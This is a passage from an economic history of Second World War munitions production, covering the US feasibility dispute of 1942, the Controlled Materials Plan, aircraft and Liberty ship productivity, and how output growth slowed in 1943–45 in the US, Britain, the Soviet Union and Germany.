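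The government also kept giving weapons priority after the war. It kept the evacuated factories in the Urals and Siberia running, often in closed towns that it removed from maps, and maintained spare capacity so that it would not have to convert civilian plants if the country was invaded again. For decades, defence took a much larger share of GNP in the Soviet Union than in the main Western powers. Economists disagree about whether this slowed Soviet growth, but it left households with less to consume.

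## The United States from 1940 to 1943, new plants and the fight over materials

The United States began its build-up with idle workers and factories, all out of reach of enemy armies and bombers. Civilian unemployment was 9.5 per cent in 1940 and below 2 per cent from 1943 to 1945, according to a VoxEU column on the American war economy. The 1940 rate amounted to a little over 5 million people. Estimates from the spring of that year were higher, at 8 million to 11.5 million, probably because most of them counted people on government relief projects as unemployed.

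The Soviet Union had no such reserve, and Britain used up much of its own while fighting. The United States could fill war orders through 1940 and most of 1941 without taking much from other uses. Economists measure this with a multiplier, the rise in total output for each extra dollar of government spending. Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn, whose work the VoxEU column summarizes, estimated a multiplier of 1.8 while factories had spare capacity, so each dollar of war orders added 80 cents of other output. Their estimate falls to 0.88 after manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. Robert Barro's estimate for the whole war is 0.6, which means that each dollar of war spending displaced 40 cents of private activity.

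Factories therefore filled up well before the main shift to war production. By Harrison's figures, military spending rose from 11 per cent of GDP in 1941 to 31 per cent in 1942. At the end of 1941 millions of people were still out of work, and the country was shorter of plant and machine tools than of people.

The unemployed were also a smaller reserve of labour than it looks. Cutting the unemployment rate from 9.5 to 2 per cent raises employment by about 8 per cent. Average weekly hours in manufacturing rose from 38 in 1940 to 45 in 1944, so each worker supplied 18 per cent more labour.

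### The call for 50,000 aircraft and the new plants

On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. The number was a political target with no production plan behind it. But because he had asked for capacity rather than a fixed number of aircraft, officials first had to find someone to pay for factories.

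Manufacturers worried, as British car firms had in 1936, that new plants would stand idle when the emergency ended. Congress offered them a tax concession in October 1940. A firm that paid for its own war plant could deduct the cost from its taxable profits over five years, much faster than the usual rules allowed.

Many firms still wanted the government to carry the risk. In August 1940 a federal lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, to do this. The army or navy certified that it needed a plant. The manufacturer supervised construction and chose the machine tools, while the Defense Plant Corporation paid for both and kept the title. It then leased the plant to the manufacturer, often for a token rent when the government was buying the whole output, and usually gave the firm an option to buy it after the war.

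The corporation invested about $7 billion by 1945. Including spending by the army, the navy and other agencies, the government paid for roughly two-thirds of the new wartime industrial plant. It owned most of the capacity in industries that had barely existed before the war, such as synthetic rubber and magnesium.

Ordinary statistics of private capital leave out the government-owned plants that private firms operated, which can make the wartime rise in output look harder to explain than it was. An essay published by the Independent Institute reports that private business capital outside farming and housing fell by 7.4 per cent between 1930 and 1944, but that Robert Gordon found a rise of 28 per cent when he added highways and these plants.

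Some new plants started production quickly. Chrysler signed a contract for an army-owned tank factory near Detroit in August 1940, finished its first tank in April 1941 and was in regular production that July, 11 months after the contract. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, a Defense Plant Corporation project, took longer. Ford began building it in the spring of 1941 and completed the first bomber about a year and a half later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, think such delays may explain why munitions were slow to appear in 1941 and early 1942. In their view, critics at the time blamed bad administration for delays that were largely due to the time needed to build factories.

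### The end of civilian car production

American firms made nearly 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, using steel, rubber and skilled workers that the war programmes also needed. The government cut the industry's quotas in the second half of the year and stopped civilian production in early February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It soon halted production of most other consumer durables too.

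How easily a factory converted depended on what it was going to make. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested monthly output for sudden changes in trend, and found one in or around January 1942 for aircraft, ships, guns and ammunition, but none for combat and motor vehicles. They argue that this last category shows no break because it includes trucks, which the army could take straight from civilian production lines. A plant that switched from cars to aircraft engines had to remove much of its machinery and wait for new tools.

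Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct war industry. Its Planning Committee wanted to convert more existing plants and build fewer new ones. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the committee's advice to use simple machine tools already in place, even at higher cost. Converting an oil refinery to war products took less than 15 per cent of the scarce materials that a comparable new plant required, and the products arrived far sooner.

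The refineries also showed how a cut in civilian demand could harm war production. TNT is made from toluene, which refineries can produce alongside gasoline. The armed forces needed about 300 million gallons of toluene a year, but American plants were producing only 60 million in March 1942. Gasoline made up about 95 percent of the value of what the two main Texas refineries sold. Motorists were short of tyres and driving less, and German submarines were sinking the tankers that carried gasoline to the east coast. A refinery whose storage tanks were full of unsold gasoline might have to stop making toluene, so one adviser suggested pumping the surplus gasoline into the ground.

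### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who chaired the War Production Board, agreed in his first months that the army and navy could go on placing orders without his prior approval. Each service drew up its own programme, and nobody with authority compared the total with what the economy could produce. The schedule for 1942 rose from $27 billion of munitions in December 1941 to $47 billion of munitions and war construction in February, and to more than $62 billion in March.

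The Planning Committee did make the comparison. Its chairman was the economist Robert Nathan, and its head of research was Simon Kuznets, who had prepared the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s. They estimated the largest national income that the labour force could be expected to produce, judged how much of it the country could shift to war within the year, and compared that amount with the cost of everything the services wanted. They also checked the result against supplies of metals and the current rate of war spending.

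| Billion dollars | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | 105–110 | about 125 |
| Munitions and war construction the committee thought feasible | 40 | 60 |
| Munitions and war construction the services had scheduled | 62.6 | 110.1 |
| Pay and food for the armed forces | 7 | 10 |
| Feasible programme with pay and food, % of national income | 43–45 | 56 |
| Services' programme with pay and food, % of national income | 63–66 | 96 |

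The percentages are calculated from the committee's figures of February and March. The services' plans for 1943 would have left 4 per cent of national income for the civilians who had to make the weapons. The plans for 1942 also required spending to rise quickly. They totaled $75 billion, including pay and some other items, an average of $6.25 billion a month. Actual spending at the start of the year was $2.5 billion a month, so with a steady rise it would have had to reach about $10 billion by December.

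On 17 March Nathan and the Board's chief statistician, Stacy May, advised Nelson to cut the 1942 programme by about a third. Their proposal, which they described as arbitrary, did not reduce aircraft or merchant ships, but it cut army weapons and ammunition from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion and war construction other than factories from $8.4 billion to $4 billion. They also wanted to stop contracts for new plants immediately, since a plant that opened in 1944 would use steel in 1942 and add nothing to output until then.

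Nelson decided to keep pressing for the higher goals, and the dispute came back in September. Kuznets now expected the country to produce $45 billion to $47 billion of munitions and construction in 1942, against a target of $55 billion. He thought $75 billion to $80 billion was possible in 1943, but the target for that year was $97 billion, including work left unfinished from 1942.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply organization, replied that the economists' judgments did not impress him and that their reports should be kept from thoughtful men. He later pointed out that the army would have to recalculate its whole supply programme if the Board changed the totals. But he admitted that the army would probably reach its 1942 targets three months late. Kuznets saw that this concession gave him most of what he wanted. Delaying a year's deliveries by three months removes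 a quarter of them from that year, about the same as cutting $97 billion to $75 billion.

In their September report, the economists granted that high targets stimulate effort and put pressure on civilian production. The Planning Committee itself had advised Nelson in March to keep Roosevelt's goal of 60,000 aircraft for 1942, mainly for psychological reasons, although it did not expect the industry to reach it. Kuznets objected that the United States had no system for keeping the parts of the programme in proportion. Factories were running ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on difficult ones. The country would end up with components that lacked matching parts and plants without materials. Army officers had made the same complaint in March, when they warned of "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns, planes without bomb sights".

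The Board accepted the argument on 13 October. Six days later Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the country could produce about $75 billion of munitions and construction in 1943, and asked them which orders to postpone into 1944. In late November they settled on a programme of about $80 billion, making the deepest cuts in equipment for the ground army.

The cuts fell unevenly because Roosevelt had given some programmes absolute priority. Kuznets calculated that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of the $75 billion, so everything else had to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. A total cut of less than a quarter meant a cut of nearly half for the programmes without priority.

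The dispute was also about the size of the army. Nathan reported in November that an army of 7.5 million men by the end of 1943 would leave industry needing 4 million workers from outside the normal labour force. His colleague Fred Searls argued that foreign soldiers could replace American ones, but foreign workers could not come to fill American factories. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute as the background to a key decision about how many men to put in uniform.

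The army had some reason to distrust the forecasts. Kuznets and his colleagues raised their estimate for 1943 from $60 billion to $75 billion or more in six months, though the March figure was at 1941 prices and rising prices may explain part of the change. May had warned in March that their estimate of national income might be too low. But the forecasters were right that industry could not meet the services' schedule. In March the services called for $47.7 billion of munitions in 1942 and $95.2 billion in 1943, excluding construction. The Board later measured actual output at $31.6 billion and $56.4 billion. The two sets of totals use different prices, so the comparison is rough, but output seems to have reached about two-thirds of the schedule in 1942 and three-fifths in 1943.

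### How priority ratings lost their meaning

Even with a smaller programme, officials had to decide which factory should get the next ton of steel. Until 1942 they did this with priority ratings. An agency marked each contract with a letter and a number, and manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and any A order before a B order.

Ratings set the order in which manufacturers filled orders but did not limit how much anyone could order. Officials could not be blamed for a late contract if they had given it the top rating, so they gave that rating to most contracts. Main contractors could also pass ratings on to their subcontractors, and these contractors too preferred the highest. By 1941 an A-1 rating was, in Landon-Lane and Rockoff's phrase, a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 officials divided A-1 into ten grades, and they later added new grades above it,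 up to AAA, but too many contracts again received the highest ratings.

Buyers responded to shortages in ways that made the shortages worse. HistoryNet reports that the army signed contracts for far more than factories could make with the materials available, and that manufacturers overstated their needs to be sure of getting something. Secretary of War Henry Stimson compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone". Firms that obtained metal hoarded it, and army loans to contractors made this easier.

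In the summer of 1942 the Board used the Production Requirements Plan to try to decide centrally how much of a long list of materials each manufacturer could buy. Thousands of firms reported their stocks and contracts on forms that did not show their production schedules. The Board could see how much copper a firm held, but not whether the firm was making too many of one part and too few of another. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, thought rivalry was the deeper problem. "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling," he wrote. In his view, the Board and the services had each resisted the other's system without running its own properly.

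### The Controlled Materials Plan

The replacement came from Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had moved to the War Production Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board. The Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon contained at least one of these metals, so controlling them would indirectly limit demand for everything else.

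Suppose mills can produce 100 tons of steel a month. The navy wants 60 tons for six escort ships, the army wants 50 for tanks, and the shipping agency wants 40 for four freighters. All three hold top ratings, and the mills fill their orders in the sequence they arrive.

| Tons of steel | Requested | Received under ratings | Received under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Army | 50 | 40 | 30 |
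| Shipping agency | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 100 |

Under the ratings, the shipping agency has no steel this month, but it has already ordered engines for four ships, and the engine factory has used steel and workers to make them. Next month the agency will ask for a higher rating, and so will everyone else. Under the plan, the Board adds up the requests, compares them with the supply and divides 100 tons among the three. The navy learns before the month begins that it can build four ships, not six, so it orders only four sets of engines.

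The real plan, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe, worked in the same way on a larger scale. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much metal its programmes needed. The Board divided the expected supply among the agencies, and each agency divided its share among its main contractors. Every allotment carried a number. Contractors passed it to their suppliers with their orders, and the suppliers did the same, until it reached a mill, which shipped the metal. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Firms that sold ordinary goods to many buyers had no single agency responsible for them, so they applied directly to the Board.

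The British had used the same principle with their steel permits, the M forms. The American version began with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). It began operating partially on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July.

In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, and the Board expected the mills to supply about 15.4 million. It allotted 16.9 million, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure. Allotting more than the supply had caused "coupon inflation" in Britain, but American contractors did not use all their allotments. In the third quarter the agencies had passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel allotted to them. Buyers do not leave allotments unused when goods are scarce, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the shortage was nearly over.

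Their finding counts against a popular account of the American war economy. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", pointing out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. But that comparison uses annual figures, and the Board's monthly index shows that output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Nathan had told the Planning Committee in October 1942 that the plan would have little influence on output in 1943.

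The plan corrected the flaw in the ratings by limiting the amount each agency could claim. It may also have had some effect before July, as agencies prepared their estimates and trimmed their programmes. But it came too late to explain the surge, which came more from plants ordered in 1940 and 1941. Cutting the 1943 programme in the autumn of 1942 probably did more to relieve the shortages, because it removed excess claims before the allotments began.

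### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build an atomic bomb, shows that a top priority rating could still work for a programme that was small relative to the economy. It cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, less than 1 per cent of one year's GDP, and about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. Its workforce peaked at around 130,000 in mid-1944, most of them construction workers and plant operators, out of some 65 million Americans in civilian jobs or in uniform.

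When Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, its priority rating was too low to get supplies ahead of the large weapons programmes. Within days he got Nelson to agree that he could issue AAA ratings when he needed them. This let him put his orders ahead of almost any others, and because they were small beside those for tanks or ships, other programmes usually lost little. If the army's whole supply programme had received the same right, the AAA rating would have become as worthless as A-1.

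Even a AAA rating did not make every material available. One of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed thousands of tons of copper for its electromagnet windings when copper was among the scarcest metals in the country. Silver conducts electricity at least as well, and the Treasury had a large stock of it, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes to use instead and returned nearly all of it after the war.

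## American aircraft and ships, 1941 to 1944

The aircraft plants and shipyards that the United States began building in 1940 and 1941 began production during 1942. According to Harrison, American factories built 24,900 combat aircraft in 1942, 54,100 in 1943 and 74,100 in 1944, more than a third of the great powers' total for those three years. American yards delivered about 50 million deadweight tons of merchant ships (the weight the ships could carry) between January 1942 and July 1945, according to *Show U S shipyards set fast wartime pace*, a newspaper summary of official figures.

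### Measuring aircraft output by weight

As in Britain, a count of aircraft understates the growth in output, because the average aircraft became heavier. The usual alternative is airframe weight, which includes the body, wings and tail but not the engines, propellers, radios and guns. Five hundred four-engined bombers contain about 12 million pounds of airframe, while the same number of light liaison aircraft, which carried messages and observers, contain less than 400,000.

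The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1945) gives both measures for military and large commercial aircraft. The totals include a small number built in Canada for the American programme, and the weights leave out spare parts.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6,019 | 19,433 | 47,653 | 85,405 | 95,237 |
| Airframe weight, million pounds | 23 | 81 | 276 | 654 | 961 |
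| Average weight, pounds | 3,800 | 4,200 | 5,800 | 7,700 | 10,100 |

Between 1940 and 1944 annual aircraft output rose 16-fold by number and 42-fold by weight. The difference was largest in 1944, when the number of aircraft built rose only 12 per cent but airframe weight rose 47 per cent, because factories were making more heavy bombers and fewer trainers.

In 1941 Britain built 87 million pounds of aircraft and the United States built 81 million. In 1944 the United States built more than four times as much as Britain.

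Weight is an imperfect measure too. A pound of bomber or fighter took about three times as much labour as a pound of trainer, so the Bureau gave combat aircraft and heavy transports three times the weighting in its production index. Among combat aircraft, a single-engined fighter took somewhat more labour per pound than a standard heavy bomber, because its builders had to fit complicated equipment into a small space.

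### More workers, then more output per hour

The Bureau's monthly indexes cover the airframe assembly plants and their subcontractors from January 1942 onward. Output peaked in March 1944. The table shows the factor by which each item grew. The fourth row is the product of the first three, apart from rounding.

| Growth factor | January to December 1942 | December 1942 to March 1944 | Whole period |
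|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.35 | 1.21 | 2.85 |
| Hours per worker | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Output per hour | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.09 |
| Output | 3.05 | 2.76 | 8.42 |

In 1942 the industry grew mainly by hiring, and over the next 15 months mainly by producing more per hour of work. Between November 1943 and March 1944 output rose by 27 per cent while the workforce shrank by 7 per cent. Longer hours added nothing over the whole period. Additional shifts did contribute, but the people who worked them appear in the table as extra workers.

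The table has no separate row for new plants, which gave the extra workers somewhere to work and also changed output per hour, at first for the worse. A newly opened plant had most of its workforce but produced very little. Firms expected a labour shortage, so they hired people before they had work for them, and experienced employees had to stop work to train the newcomers. Production sometimes halted because parts had not arrived. Older plants had problems too, because they had to fit extensions around buildings not designed for mass production.

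During 1943 the large new plants approached their planned production rates. They were mostly making models that older plants had already put into production, so engineers there had solved many of the problems. Large orders for a standard model also made it worthwhile to buy machines that did only one job, such as automatic riveters for big sections of the structure. In some plants, workers installed the equipment in a bomber's nose while the nose was still in four pieces, so more of them could reach it. Assembly plants also passed more work to other firms, and subcontractors' share of the industry's workers rose from about 10 per cent in 1941 to more than 20 per cent in 1944.

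The Bureau also found that each time a plant doubled the total weight it had built of a model, its labour hours per pound fell by about 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent on the learning curve the industry expected. But the Bureau left out plants that had built few aircraft or reported doubtful figures, and all reports from before December 1942. The 30 per cent therefore describes plants that had got production going, and a planner could not count on it for a factory that was still being organized.

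### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, became the best-known example of a slow start. The plant was meant to build the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and was already making in San Diego. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited San Diego in January 1941 and saw workers fitting many of the parts by hand. He proposed to build the bombers the way Ford built cars and to finish one bomber an hour.

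Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, completed its first bomber in September 1942, and had finished only about 56 by the end of that year. Output rose through 1943 and passed 400 a month in the spring of 1944, close to the planned rate. Ford took three years to reach full production, a year longer than the British car firms had needed for the Mercury engine.

The tools caused much of the delay. Aircraft firms usually shaped metal with soft dies, which were cheap and quick to replace but wore out after fairly few parts. Ford preferred the hard steel dies of the car industry, which could stamp very large numbers of identical parts but took months to make. Consolidated had also made its drawings for skilled workers who would adjust parts during assembly, so Ford's engineers had to redraw much of the aircraft before they could design the tools.

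The Army Air Forces kept changing the bomber's design as crews reported what it lacked in combat. A small change to a part could make a steel die useless. Ford wanted to freeze the design and build a long run, but the Air Forces did not want hundreds of bombers that crews could not safely take into battle. Many of Willow Run's early bombers went to training units.

Workers were also hard to keep. The plant stood in farmland about 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and the government was rationing gasoline and tyres. Many workers were drafted or left for factories closer to home, and in some months more people left than joined. The workforce peaked at about 42,000 in 1943, far below early forecasts. The government built housing near the plant, and Ford moved some of the work to its other factories, which already had workers living nearby.

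By 1944 the investment in tools was paying off. At the Bureau's figure of roughly 24,000 pounds of airframe per heavy bomber, 400 bombers a month come to about 115 million pounds a year, more than the entire American industry produced in 1941. Ford built nearly 7,000 complete Liberators by 1945 and parts for almost 1,900 more, which other firms assembled. Hard dies were worthwhile because the war lasted long enough to use them. If the war in Europe had ended in early 1943, Willow Run would have contributed almost nothing to it.

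### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a simple cargo ship that the US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, ordered from 1941. It was slow, at about 11 knots, and used an old type of steam engine because the navy needed the factories that made modern turbines. Sixteen yards built 2,699 of them (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*), the longest production run of any class of ship up to that time.

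Shipbuilders traditionally assembled a hull piece by piece on the ways, the sloping berths from which they launched it. A ship occupied its berth until the hull was ready to float, so the number of berths limited the yard's output. The Liberty yards did much of this work elsewhere:

1. Steel plates arrived on the inland side of the yard and went to a large prefabrication area.
2. Workers welded the plates into big sections, such as the bow, the double bottom and parts of the deckhouse.
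3. Cranes or rail wagons carried the sections to the ways, where other cranes lifted them into place for welders to join.
4. After the launch, workers at a nearby dock finished the painting, joinery and electrical work, and added the rigging and lifeboats.
5. The yard usually started another hull on the empty berth within a day.

Welding made this easier than riveting would have. On the ground, workers could turn a section so the welder worked downwards, which is faster and easier to learn than working overhead. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders did about a third of the direct labour.

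A yard with ten berths that keeps each hull in a berth for 100 days can launch about 36 ships a year. If prefabrication and practice cut the time to 20 days, the same yard can launch about 180. Naval Gazing (2021), a blog on naval history, reports that the average time in a berth did fall by 80 per cent between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. The Oregon yard of Henry Kaiser, a construction magnate who had recently entered shipbuilding, reached 17 days in mid-1943. With eleven berths, that pace would have produced about 19 ships a month.

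Total building time, from the start of the hull to delivery, fell as sharply. West Coast yards had averaged 309 days per ship in the First World War, according to Time. According to Thompson, each yard's first Liberty ships took more than six months, and by late 1943 a ship took 30 days. A Kaiser yard in Richmond, California, set the record with the *Robert E. Peary*, which it launched in under five days in November 1942 and delivered three days later. The yard had prefabricated far more of the ship than usual and put an enormous workforce on it for publicity, so the record is a poor guide to what shipyards could sustain.

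Labour per ship fell less than building time. The standard source is Searle's *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs* (1946), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published in December 1945. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55 per cent, so an hour of work produced 2.2 times as much. Output per hour therefore grew at a compound rate of about 30 per cent a year, far above normal peacetime rates. Later writers often give the rate as 40 per cent, apparently because they divided the total gain of 122 per cent by three.

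Comparisons of single ships show larger gains. At the Calship yard in Los Angeles, the first Liberty ship took 1.73 million labour hours and the fastest took 406,000, according to ATD (2005), a training organization. But a yard's first ship took unusually many hours because its workers were still learning the job and the yard itself was unfinished. The average for the whole programme was 592,000 hours, according to *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, on the website of the SS John W. Brown, a surviving Liberty ship.

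The yards also needed many more workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* counts 168,000 people in all American shipyards, naval and merchant, in June 1940, 556,000 in December 1941 and 1.72 million in December 1943. Established yards could not absorb so many. Employment on the Atlantic coast, which had nearly four-fifths of shipyard workers in early 1940, rose about sevenfold to its peak, while employment on the Pacific and Gulf coasts rose more than 30-fold. Many of the newcomers did not stay, and the Bureau's *Monthly Labor Review* (1944) described high turnover and fairly high absenteeism throughout the industry.

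In 1944 the yards employed about 5 per cent fewer people on average than in 1943 but delivered some 30 per cent more naval tonnage. They also built slightly more merchant ships, with a slightly greater total weight. The deadweight tonnage of those ships, which measures how much they could carry, fell by about 3 million because the yards were building more types that carried less cargo for their size. Merchant shipbuilding therefore appears to have shrunk if measured by deadweight alone.

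### Fixing a design and changing it

The Maritime Commission could leave the Liberty design almost unchanged because a slow cargo ship was still useful in 1944. The later Victory ship was several knots faster, which made it harder for submarines to attack, but yards that switched to it lost some of the productivity they had gained from repetition. They had to rebuild some of their berths, and some yards laid off workers during the rebuilding.

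Aircraft became obsolete much faster, so the Air Forces could not leave a design unchanged for years. As a compromise, they bought standard aircraft from the factories and sent them to separate modification centres, where workers added the latest equipment. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) describes this arrangement as a way to make mass production possible, because before the war each buyer had usually ordered aircraft to its own specifications. Factories could then introduce changes in batches, without interrupting the line for each one.

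The arrangement also makes the factories look more productive than the whole system was. Factory reports of hours per aircraft cover the standard model before modification, so they exclude work at the modification centres. An aircraft that needed several more weeks of work before it could fight still counted as finished when it left the factory. The reports therefore understate total labour per aircraft, but the effect on the trend is less certain because the factory figures don't include the extra work, which may have grown or shrunk.

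### Cracked hulls and faulty engines

The most serious quality problem was fractures in the welded ships. On 16 January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker, split almost in two in calm water at a dock in Portland, Oregon. A Liberty ship, the *John P. Gaines*, broke apart in the North Pacific that November, and ten people died. A government board reported in 1946 that nearly 1,000 of about 4,700 welded merchant ships had developed fractures. Most of the fractures were small, and only a handful of ships sank or broke in two.

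The steel was one cause. The metallurgist Constance Tipper, who studied the failures at Cambridge University, found that it became brittle in cold water, so a crack could spread through it quickly. Welding also let cracks spread further, because a welded hull is in effect one continuous piece of steel, without the plate edges that usually stop a crack in a riveted hull. Many fractures began at the square corners of the cargo hatches, which concentrated the stress.

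Inexperienced welders made some of the faults, but better workmanship alone would not have prevented the fractures. The yards had built all-welded ships on a vast scale before engineers understood how such hulls behaved in cold seas. In a slower programme, engineers might have found the problem after dozens of ships, when it would have been cheaper to correct. Serious fractures became less common after yards applied fairly simple remedies, reinforcing the hatch corners and riveting steel straps along the hulls to stop cracks from spreading.

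In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman reported that a Curtiss-Wright aircraft engine plant at Lockland, Ohio, had delivered defective engines after inspectors falsified tests. Officials judged the plant by the number of engines it shipped, so Curtiss-Wright had little incentive to find faults. After the Army Air Forces tightened inspections, output fell sharply for several months.

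## Where the production surges levelled off, 1943 to 1945

American factories nearly doubled their munitions output in 1943. In 1944 they raised it by only about a tenth, and British output did not rise at all. Growth slowed partly because Britain had run out of people to recruit, but also because governments cut orders for some weapons while raising orders for others.

The table uses Harrison's series for the three countries, with GDP in 1990 US dollars. The online version corrects a spreadsheet error that overstated Soviet GDP in the 1998 book. The defence burden is at current prices for the United States and Britain and at 1937 prices for the Soviet Union. An asterisk marks a year in which the aircraft count covers only some months, and all the counts stop in August 1945.

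| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real GDP, $ billion** | | | | | | | | |
| United States | 800 | 869 | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 | 1,474 |
| Britain | 284 | 287 | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 | 331 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 366 | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 | 343 |
| **Defence burden, % of national income** | | | | | | | | |
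| United States | – | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | – |
| Britain | – | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | – |
| **Combat aircraft, thousands** | | | | | | | | |
| United States | – | – | – | 1.4* | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 | 37.5* |
| Britain | – | 1.3* | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 | 9.9* |
| Soviet Union | – | – | – | 8.2* | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 19.1* |

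American GDP in 1944 was 87 per cent above its 1938 level, while Soviet GDP was about the same as in 1938. Part of the Soviet rise in 1940 probably came from the annexation of eastern Poland, the Baltic states and other territory with more than 20 million people.

### How growth slowed

The next table gives each year's output as a multiple of the year before. The munitions rows use Raymond Goldsmith's estimates, which Harrison reprinted in 1988, and the Soviet row uses Harrison's own figures for value added in defence industry.

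| Output as a multiple of the previous year's | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence industry | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| British combat aircraft | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| British munitions | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| American combat aircraft | – | – | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| American munitions | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| German munitions | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

An industry that adds the same amount of output each year grows at a falling rate, but in these war industries the yearly additions shrank too. The Soviet defence industry added 21.9 billion rubles of output in 1942, 9.1 billion in 1943 and 4.5 billion in 1944. Britain added 4,600 combat aircraft to its annual output in 1941 but only 1,500 in 1944, when output rose 7 per cent. Heavier bombers offset some of the slowdown in aircraft numbers, but in the United States, at least, aircraft output also grew more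 slowly in 1944 when measured by weight.

Germany's munitions output accelerated while the other countries' slowed. It did not grow in 1941, although defence spending rose that year from 40 to 52 per cent of national income. Much of the money went to soldiers' pay. By Harrison's 1988 estimate, Germany spent 1.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay in 1939, but only 0.8 times as much in 1941. Germany adopted mass production in 1942 and 1943, much later than its enemies, and doubled its munitions output between 1942 and 1944, making gains that the Allies had already made. Its GDP fell by 29 per cent in 1945.

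### Shortages and reduced orders

Britain came closest to a physical limit. In the summer of 1943 the government ran out of new recruits to allocate in its manpower budgets, and munitions output stayed level from then on. The government could still move workers from one weapon to another, and tank output nearly halved between 1942 and 1944 while aircraft output rose. Britain could make fewer tanks partly because it had a foreign supplier, and by 1944 almost 40 per cent of its armaments came from overseas.

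The American cuts are harder to explain by shortages. Tank output fell from 38,500 in 1943 to 20,500 in 1944, and gun and rifle output also fell steeply, while factories built 20,000 more combat aircraft than the year before. In 1943, steel buyers were already leaving part of their allotments unused. Donald Nelson of the War Production Board called manpower the most critical factor in war production in 1944, but he also wrote that the country had local shortages of workers, never an overall one. Unlike the British and Soviet governments, the American government never ordered industrial workers into particular jobs.

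American munitions orders and labour supply were still connected. The armed forces grew from 4 million people in 1942 to 11.4 million in 1944, while munitions output per soldier fell from $5,400 to $3,700. If the government had kept raising munitions orders during this expansion, it might well have run into the general labour shortage that Nelson said it had avoided.

Soviet mortar production was cut most sharply. Factories made 230,000 mortars in 1942, 69,400 in 1943 and 7,100 in 1944, while total defence industry output rose by a third. Mortars are simple weapons, and a country that could build 29,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1944 could have kept making mortars if the army had wanted them.

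Labour limited Soviet defence industry as a whole, because the government had decided to use workers elsewhere. The specialized weapons plants employed 2.9 million people in both 1943 and 1944. Civilian industry gained 1.2 million workers between those years, because the government was repairing the damage done by the excessive mobilization of 1942. The weapons plants could therefore increase output in 1944 only by producing more per worker.

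Some factories could not run at all. Harrison describes a common pattern in which officials order more plant than the economy can supply with workers and materials. In June 1917 the German interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained that finished and half-finished factories stood idle everywhere for lack of coal and labour, and that Germany would have had more munitions if the army had relied on existing plants. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States also opened some plants they could not operate, and the Soviet Union moved some it could not restart. Harrison considers these cases untypical in Britain and the Soviet Union. The United States could absorb the waste because it had so many other resources, but in Germany in 1917 the waste worsened a shortage that was already destroying the economy.

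### How fast countries shifted resources to war

The table compares how quickly six countries raised their defence burden, with the richest country first. The rises are in percentage points of national income. All the burdens except the Soviet one are at current prices.

| | GDP per head, 1938 | Rise in first full year of war | Largest two-year rise | Peak burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6,134 | 20 | 31 or 32 (1941–43) | 42% |
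| Britain | $5,983 | 29 | 38 (1939–41) | 55% |
| Germany | $5,126 | 17 | 29 (1939–41) | about 75% |
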